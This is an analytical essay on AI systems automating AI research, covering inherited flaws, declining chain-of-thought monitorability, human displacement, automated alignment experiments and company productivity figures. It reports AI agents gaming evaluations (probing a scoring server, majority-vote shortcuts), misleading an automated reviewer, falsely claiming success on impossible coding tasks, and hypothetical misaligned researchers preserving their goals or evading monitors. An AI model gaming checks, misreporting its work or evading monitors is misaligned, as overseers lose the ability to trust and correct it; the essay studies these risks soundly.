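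The effect may also depend on the training method. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a technique that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, this route poses less risk for developers who train all of a model's weights. But because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customer training service works, the researchers concentrated on models with public weights, and the cause of the results in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is harder to identify.

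The strongest reason to doubt that flaws will compound is that developers give a new model fresh alignment training, test it and fix the problems they find. Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, though his essay gives no figures for this comparison. If OpenAI's judgement is correct, at least one recent generation behaved better than the one before, even though AI was doing more of the company's research.

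But developers remove the flaws their tests find, so the flaws that remain are disproportionately ones the tests miss. A falling rate of observed misbehavior could therefore mean either that models are improving or that their remaining flaws are harder to detect. Full RSI would make this problem worse if a model designed both its successor and the tests, because the same blind spot could affect both.

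Fresh training can also introduce new problems. Pachocki warned that if developers train a model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its seemingly aligned thoughts to justify whatever achieves its goal. He thought this had probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Because this flaw comes from the new training rather than from an earlier model, training each generation afresh won't necessarily make it safer. The evidence so far supports the claim that traits can pass between models unnoticed, but it doesn't yet show whether they would compound.

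### Visibility

Reasoning models write out their steps before they act, and chain-of-thought monitoring means checking that text for signs of misbehavior. This monitoring can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A monitor may catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out, and can sometimes distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

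The method depends on how developers train the model. Pachocki said that OpenAI rewards the outcome of a model's reasoning and tries to leave the reasoning itself alone, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from pressure to look presentable but also to stop competitors from training their models on it. This leaves outsiders dependent on OpenAI to report what its models are thinking.

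Nobody claimed that the method was perfect. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described it as promising but said that some misbehavior goes unnoticed. Their coauthors included Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Fourteen months later, Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons:

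- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the boundary between the text they train and the text they leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at changing it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't reason in words, so the written text accounts for less of what they can do.

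Some models can now complete complex, multi-step tasks without writing a chain of thought, according to Fortune (2026). A few days before Pachocki's essay, Fortune (2026) also covered a report by The Information that Astra used recurrent depth, a technique in which part of the reasoning doesn't take place in natural language. The technique needs less computing power per request, which appeals to customers who complain about costs. Pachocki didn't include it among his reasons.

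People could lose control, the argument goes, because they can correct a system only if they know it is misbehaving. Reading its reasoning has been one of the best ways to find out, but this method is becoming less reliable. Unless something replaces it, developers will miss more misbehavior as systems become more capable of causing harm.

These problems can arise without AI building AI, but self-improvement makes them more serious. If agents whose reasoning people can't read do AI research, people can't see why they chose the next model's design or training data. An automated researcher might also make the problem worse. If its task were to make models cheaper to run, it could well choose a design that doesn't reason in words, unless someone had told it that people must be able to read the new model's reasoning.

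Goldstein fears a more extreme scenario, in which a system rewrites its own algorithms until its structure becomes "mathematically illegible" to people. He acknowledges that Anthropic's report doesn't discuss this. The scenario is speculative, and the reasons Pachocki gives are enough to cause concern without it.

Developers can still record a model's actions and restrict its access to other systems, so losing some of this visibility doesn't have to mean losing control. Pachocki is hopeful that OpenAI can make chains of thought easier to monitor again, for instance by better understanding how different training objectives interact. He also wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that directly access activity inside the network, which could help even when a model doesn't put its reasoning into words.

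OpenAI was still researching them when Pachocki wrote his essay, though, and they may be difficult, given Amodei's admission about how little anyone understands of a model's internals. Pachocki's warning also deserves some extra weight because he was describing the decline of what he called OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking its alignment work, and a company has little to gain from exaggerating that kind of weakness. His essay did not include the results of the evaluations, which would have made the size of the problem easier to judge.

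Pachocki expected AI progress to be limited increasingly by how confident developers are in their monitoring. If companies refuse to build what they can't monitor, poorer monitoring would slow them down and leave people in control. The danger is that companies will carry on regardless, perhaps because the models still seem to behave well.

### Displacement

According to Qubit, Kaplan told the *Guardian* that giving AI the autonomy to direct its own development was in some ways the biggest risk, because it amounted to letting AI loose. He was describing a choice that people will have to make, but they could also lose control gradually without choosing to.

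In this version, AI first takes over the work it does well, and people move to reviewing it. The work then grows faster than they can review it, so they begin to skim, check only a sample or have another AI system assess it. After a while they approve almost everything, and although they still have the authority to reject work, they no longer know enough about it to disagree.

Anthropic has already seen the beginning of this process. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic warned that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. But reviewers have to read the extra code whether or not it is useful. If engineers used to spend an hour a day reading each other's code, reading eight times as much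 with the same care would take the whole working day.

The company's automated Claude reviewer can take on some of this work. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. But a company that relies on Claude both to write code and to check it has to worry about mistakes that the writer and the reviewer are both prone to.

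One Anthropic employee described days when everything works well and others when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". This is a single remark, but it illustrates how a person may not notice how little of their work they understand while it is going smoothly.

The same could happen with choosing the direction of research. Anthropic says that work with highly capable models has produced far more ideas than it can pursue. It would be natural for researchers to ask Claude for a shortlist. A researcher who picked from that list would still formally set the direction, but Claude would already have ruled out most of the alternatives.

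A fair reply is that every large organization works this way. The head of a drug company can't check each experiment, but that doesn't mean the laboratory staff have taken over. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding in November that human researchers remained in control at Anthropic and that the speed-up came largely from using AI as a research assistant. However, METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

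Anthropic's review bottleneck is slightly reassuring, because it means people still insist on reviewing the work. If it disappeared, it would be important to know whether better tools had made careful review faster or reviewers had stopped being careful. The company would ship more code in either case, so its productivity figures wouldn't show which had happened.

The comparison with an ordinary organization also has a weakness, because delegation is safest when someone independent can check the result. The head of a drug company can ask a different scientist to repeat an experiment, and the two are unlikely to share the same hidden flaw. A company that asks one copy of a model to check another has much less reason to trust their agreement, since both copies may have the same flaw.

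METR (2026) provided such a check in May, when it published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which had access to additional private material, did not think in its original review that the report adequately supported this conclusion, though that doesn't mean it thought the risk was high. Outside review can therefore be more than a formality, at least when the reviewers have enough access and time. If new generations arrived every few weeks, as in the speed example, a review published months after the company's report would cover a model that the company had already replaced.

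Companies could test whether their reviewers are paying attention by secretly adding known errors to some of the code and experimental results that reviewers must approve, then counting how many they catch. If reviewers caught fewer as AI did more of the work, companies would have evidence of displacement long before anyone handed over control.

### How much automation each argument needs

*Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, offers the best general objection to the executives' warnings. He thinks the real danger is limited to AI controlling its own successors, and that public debate has stretched it to cover ordinary uses of AI. If he is right, the executives' arguments should apply mainly to full recursive self-improvement.

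The inheritance argument fits his description best. While people choose the training data, check the AI judges and study each model before using it, they have several chances to stop a flaw from passing to the next model. Partial automation already gives flaws some ways to pass on, but it is much more plausible that they would compound over a long series of models if nobody intervenes between them.

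The most extreme version of the speed argument, in which each generation takes only days or weeks, also requires something close to full RSI. By Amdahl's law, people would probably have to do almost none of the work for development to move that fast. A milder version applies to partial automation. Even if development only doubles in speed, testing can fall behind if the testers don't speed up as well.

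Visibility can decline without any self-improvement, and Pachocki was writing about models that already existed. Displacement is almost by definition a problem of partial automation, since under full RSI people have already given up the choices they would be in danger of losing. Hyperdimensional calls for people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and displacement can leave them in control only in name. A ban on full RSI would do little about either declining visibility or displacement.

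These problems also affect one another. Reviewers with too much code to read will rely more on monitoring, so a decline in monitoring will affect them more. Poor monitoring also makes inherited flaws easier to miss, and a faster pace leaves less time to find them. But an improvement in one area can also help the others. A company that could reliably see why its models act as they do would catch more inherited flaws, and its reviewers could spend their time on the decisions that most needed a person.

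## The claim that automated researchers will solve alignment

OpenAI and Anthropic hope that AI systems will help develop the better training and monitoring methods that these dangers call for. In its full form, the safety-benefit claim describes a cycle. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a critique from the British government's AI Security Institute, set it out roughly as follows:

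1. Developers build an AI agent that can do alignment research, and satisfy themselves that it isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of the agent work with people to find ways of aligning a more capable successor.
3. People and agents combine the evidence into an estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming.
4. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the successor, which joins the research on the model after it.

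People hand over more of the alignment research to AI with each generation of models. The hope is that each model can do the research needed to align the next, as long as the next is only slightly more capable. The plan resembles a proof by induction because it needs a trustworthy first model and a reliable step from each model to the next.

### From Superalignment to the September posts

In July 2023 OpenAI said that it had no way to steer a superintelligent AI or prevent it from going rogue. Its methods relied on people to judge a model's behavior, which they would not be able to do reliably for models much smarter than themselves. The company planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it with vast computing power and align superintelligence step by step.

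OpenAI gave the job to a new team, Superalignment, led by its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview that month, Leike said the deadline was mid-2027 and that OpenAI was committing 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and Leike joined Anthropic. The team's deadline for solving the problem was about nine months before the date by which OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

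In September 2026, OpenAI claimed more tentatively that automated research "could" help solve alignment. Its 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, but it now wants an automated AI researcher to advance "deep learning and alignment" together. It did not reserve a share of computing power for alignment in either of its September posts. OpenAI might need AI's help because, according to Pachocki's essay, developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations. Pachocki thought they were unlikely to develop one soon "without the help of more powerful AI".

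### Weak teachers and strong students

An April 2026 Anthropic project tested a narrow version of the claim. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents research whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model, as teacher, stands in for people, and the strong model, as student, stands in for AI smarter than people. Leike, a coauthor, had studied the same problem with others at OpenAI in 2023.

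The teacher and the student were both small open models, with the student about eight times the size of the teacher. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The researchers measured the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 and the best possible score were 80, a student that scored 70 would have a PGR of 0.5.

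Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which shared findings and code, then reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 combined hours of work. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents did worse with a fixed workflow and best when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

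The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The two people were adapting published methods and had at most 336 hours between them, including time for sleep. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose methods by their results on the same test that produced the 0.97.

The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse.

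When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give it a PGR of 0.78, so they may not have tried the best method at that scale. They suspect they applied the idea badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model to express its preferences. A single failed attempt isn't strong evidence that automated research can't improve production models, but the study reports no successful one.

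Some agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One agent working on mathematics noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. An agent working on coding ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but the agents tended to find another loophole after one was patched.

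People chose the problem and the scoring. Anthropic picked this problem partly because it has a single objective measure of success, and warned that most alignment problems are much less neat. It also picked the problem because a general method for training strong models with weak supervision could teach agents to do research that people struggle to judge, which would remove one of the main obstacles to the whole cycle. The coding and Sonnet 4 results suggest that the agents had not found such a method.

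### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment was closer to the everyday work of aligning a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models. These behaviors included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

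Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write a short paper describing its method and then train the model for about half an hour on one chip. It could not see the test questions or train the model to imitate a stronger one. The system locked each paper before any results came in, so an agent couldn't change its account of the method afterwards.

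The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score it closed. They used three to five benchmarks per failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30% (√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3). A method that failed to improve the model's score on even one benchmark received a combined score of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

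Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, the trained models nearly always did better than the originals.

For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20%.

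Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing the results, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat, while the human score of 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one.

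The difference in cost may matter more than whether the agents or the researchers did better. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues envision people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods. That seems reasonable even if experienced researchers would have outperformed the agents given more time.

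Chen and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the full cycle, in which they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

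This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can help align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge it, and the audit covered only ten failures, far fewer than Anthropic's full training has to deal with. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which may cause some of the worst behavior.

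Most of the methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. In 2023 OpenAI said that superintelligence would require "new scientific and technical breakthroughs". The August results are good evidence that AI can refine known methods cheaply, but they don't include such a breakthrough.

### Who aligns the aligner?

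In *Fortune*, Kahn called OpenAI's case for defensive AI circular, but he left out the end of Pachocki's sentence, "against the dangers posed by other AI". He took Pachocki to mean that recursive self-improvement might be the best defense, which Pachocki had not said. The charge of circularity is stronger against automated alignment research. If developers don't know how to align an AI system, they can't assume that the system they ask to solve the problem is aligned. A misaligned system might recommend training methods that preserve its own goals in its successor.

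One reply is to start with a system that people can still assess, which is why OpenAI's 2023 plan called for an automated researcher of only roughly human level. Another is that people don't have to trust a researcher if they can check its work, just as a mathematician can accept a proof without knowing anything about its author's character. In the August study, too, methods were judged by testing the trained model, regardless of the agent's intentions.

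These replies show that the plan isn't circular in principle, but checking can make it circular in practice. The monitor that looked for cheating in the August study was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most often an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

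Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. That optimism depends on the kind of chain-of-thought monitoring that Pachocki says is becoming less reliable. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

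### Honest agents, wrong answers

Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for people to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model's honesty is much harder, and experts can be wrong about such questions for years, as physicists were when they thought light traveled through an ether.

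Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated researchers' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Models already misreport their work when a task is hard enough. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

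Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers which each suggest that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was initially 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper. The odds would then be only about 2 to 1, leaving about a 33% chance of scheming. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce papers faster than anyone can work out which assumptions the papers share.

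In most sciences, later experiments correct mistakes like these, but in alignment research, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

The same difficulty could make AI more useful for building capabilities than for alignment. Researchers can quickly check whether a model writes better code by running the code, but they can't safely check whether a powerful model would betray its users by putting it in a position to cause serious harm and waiting. Pachocki acknowledges a related bias in training, where current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Both Anthropic experiments used alignment problems with a numerical score, so their success can't show that the difficulty has been overcome.

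Wen and colleagues at Anthropic have a good answer to part of this. They argue that people who spend time on well-specified problems have less time for vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgment, so agents could free up time for that work by taking over the well-specified problems. This would be useful even if AI never became good at the vaguer work. But the argument supports only the modest claim that AI will help with alignment. Automation also gives people more results to evaluate, and Anthropic expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck.

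Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out how serious the problem is. Researchers could give agents the records of a finished project whose outcome the agents can't know, and see whether they reach the right conclusion. Or one team could ask an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team tries to find them. If the second team missed most of them, it would be hard to defend a safety assessment based on similar papers.

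### Speeding up both sides

Even trustworthy automated alignment research might not make the next model safer if AI also speeds up everything else. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model and researchers need twelve to learn how to align it.

| | Months to build | Months to align | Alignment work done when the model is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without automation | 6 | 12 | Half |
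| Both twice as fast | 3 | 6 | Half |
| Building three times as fast, alignment twice | 2 | 6 | A third |
| Only alignment twice as fast | 6 | 6 | All |

These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether alignment speeds up *more* than the rest. Pachocki accepts this, warning that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence. Chen and colleagues give a reason it might not. Their agents could try many ideas because testing each one took only half an hour of training, but more serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. Researchers would then need many long runs to observe a failure reliably, let alone fix it.

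Pachocki answers critics who want to separate progress in alignment from progress in capabilities by arguing that the two have usually come together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers, is an alignment method that was also key to building the first AI assistants. Advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. On this view, researchers can't solve alignment first and then return to building smarter systems, because some of the best alignment ideas depend on having those systems.

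His examples show that better models can lead to better alignment methods, but not that those methods will arrive in time or keep working. The kind of progress that produced chain-of-thought monitoring is already making it less effective. And if alignment can't advance without capabilities, the last row of the table is unattainable, which weakens the case for relying on automated research to close the gap.

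The experiments suggest that the link is weaker than that. The agents in the August study did most of their work on small models that anyone can download, and their methods also worked on somewhat larger ones. The failure on Sonnet 4 is a reason not to extrapolate too far, but researchers probably still have more to learn from existing models.

Automation could also shorten the delay needed to finish alignment work. In the table, a company that waits until its model is aligned waits six months without automation, but only three if AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work. This is a good reason to combine automated alignment research with coordinated slowdowns where needed, as Pachocki wants to do. A company that didn't wait would still release each model with half the alignment work unfinished, and would do so twice as often.

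## What the companies' own figures show

Whether alignment can keep up depends on how much AI speeds up everything else, and most measurements of that speedup come from the companies themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, described some observers who saw AI's growing role in AI research as a sign that full automation was on its way, and others who saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have published many more figures since then, but most of these measure how much work AI does rather than how much sooner the next model arrives.

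### Counting code

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in February 2025. That figure probably slightly understates how much of the code was written automatically, because Anthropic can't trace every line to Claude and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

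The percentage leaves out everything engineers do besides writing code. It also gives a line that fixes a failing training run the same weight as a line of boilerplate. The percentage could be high even if nobody had become faster, for example if engineers who used to spend an hour writing code now spent that hour explaining to Claude what they wanted and correcting the result.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer is better evidence of a speedup. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 when agents could work alone for longer. This timing makes it likely that AI caused the increase. Anthropic warned that the figure overstates the gain in productivity. One possible reason is that most of Claude's code seems to add to what people would have written rather than replace it. If engineers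 merge eight times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024.

Additional code is often less valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done. The fixes were useful, but it would be a mistake to credit Claude with four years of labor, because Anthropic had not been willing to pay a person to do it.

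### Four times the output?

Anthropic's staff poll avoids that problem. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

The survey's weakness is that people estimated their own productivity by comparing their job with an imagined version of it without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

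Other estimates are lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers slower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times. Some of the difference may be because Mythos is a better model. But outsiders found a fourfold gain hard to believe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in the title of a post that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the figure were true (the post is on a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

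Anthropic itself gave a much lower figure for research as a whole. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### From faster tasks to faster research

Amdahl's law shows how staff can produce four times as much while research moves less than twice as fast. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole process goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole process goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster, and it can never go more than five times faster, however fast AI does that 80%.

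It is tempting to use Claude's 80% of merged code as *p*, but that would be wrong. In the formula, *p* is the share of *time* that the work took before AI sped it up. Nobody has published that share for Anthropic, and it matters a great deal:

| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
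| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If writing code used to take a quarter of the time needed to develop a model, automating it perfectly would speed up development by only a third.

Anthropic's poll and its August judgement are therefore compatible. Suppose the fourfold gain is real but applies only to the work staff do themselves. If that work originally took less than two-thirds of the total time, the whole process will be less than twice as fast. The rest of the time could easily be spent waiting for experiments to finish, and a better coding agent does little to shorten that wait.

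The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but researchers run more experiments when experiments become easier to set up. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It also said that its computing power had grown significantly since 2025, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase. The additional experiments will speed up progress only if they are worth running.

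### A fixed exercise and a real decision

Anthropic's 52-fold figure comes from a fixed exercise in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model, and the code must still pass correctness checks. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

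Every model starts from the same code, so the exercise is useful for comparing models. It is less useful for comparing them with people, because a researcher given several weeks might achieve well over a fourfold speedup. It also doesn't measure how much faster real training could become. A program can speed up 52-fold only if it was very inefficient to begin with, and companies have already spent years tuning the code that trains their largest models. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel already running at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. At Google, AlphaEvolve sped up a real kernel by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

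The exercise also sets Claude's goal. To test Claude's judgement about what to do next, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had chosen a direction that sent the work off course. It showed several models the session up to that moment and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's idea better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

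These were moments when the researcher had done badly, so a merely sensible suggestion had a good chance of winning. Anthropic acknowledged that this was not a like-for-like comparison. To check whether its judge was biased, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The models won only about 20% of the time, which makes it unlikely that the judge was simply biased toward AI answers.

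The two results suggest that Mythos Preview would be a poor replacement for the researcher but a much better second opinion for one who is stuck. If a share *w* of all the researcher's decisions were weak and the rest strong, the model would win 0.64*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) of them. It would win more than half only if *w* were above 0.68, which means the researcher would have to make weak choices more than two-thirds of the time.

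The trend is still worth taking seriously, because the later model did better on the same set of moments. But people tend to drop the qualification when they repeat the number. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, list it among the best evidence for acceleration and write that Mythos Preview "beat humans 64% of the time", without mentioning how Anthropic chose the moments.

### OpenAI's busy agents

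By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each is eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked, so the ratio at least tripled in about two and a half months. Nobody at OpenAI has claimed that research became three times as fast over that period. Runtime measures what goes into research, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends them finding a serious bug.

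Use of the agents is also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and infrastructure staff. The ratio of 3.1 is therefore a poor guide to a typical person's day.

Willison (2026) noticed that the median researcher's spending stayed around $150 a day into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, some of the increase may reflect a higher price per request rather than more requests.

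Cunningham and colleagues also quote OpenAI's figure that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth is real, but it looks dramatic mostly because OpenAI was using so little before.

OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more relevant. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The analysis covers only tasks with a clear outcome, which may leave out much of the vaguest and hardest work.

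People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention could be a short hint or a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much work people did. It matters for the 2028 target because a large project contains many such tasks. If an agent had an even chance of completing each one without help, and the tasks were independent, it would complete ten in a row unaided about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Real tasks aren't independent, but a system that delivers whole projects will need to be far more reliable than this, or much better at noticing and fixing its own mistakes.

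### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, Anthropic tried to cover AI research and development as a whole, not only code. It rated how much of the work Claude was doing on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, Claude collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

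Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

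The rise from under 1% to 26% is clearer evidence of delegation than of faster work. A team could hand a quarter of its work to Claude because Claude is cheaper, and still finish on the same day as before. The rise may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If Claude was almost able to lead many of the tasks it was collaborating on in February, a modest improvement would have let it lead a lot of them at about the same time. Progress could later look slow for the same reason, once Claude already leads the easier tasks.

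Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. People are more likely to leave a record of a task they delegated than of an idea they had on the way to work, so the ratings could undercount the human contribution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Its plan to let outside evaluators monitor these metrics from inside the company would help with both problems, especially if they rated a sample of the work themselves.

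According to the same publication, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. The low rate could mean either that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses much of what they try.

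A second system reads transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automatic review and sends around 50 to people. Business Today reports that it flags one or two in every thousand, which implies that it processes 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see roughly one in every one to two million this way. People also supervise agents in their daily work, but at this scale Anthropic's safety depends heavily on whether its automatic monitors pick the right transcripts for people to review.

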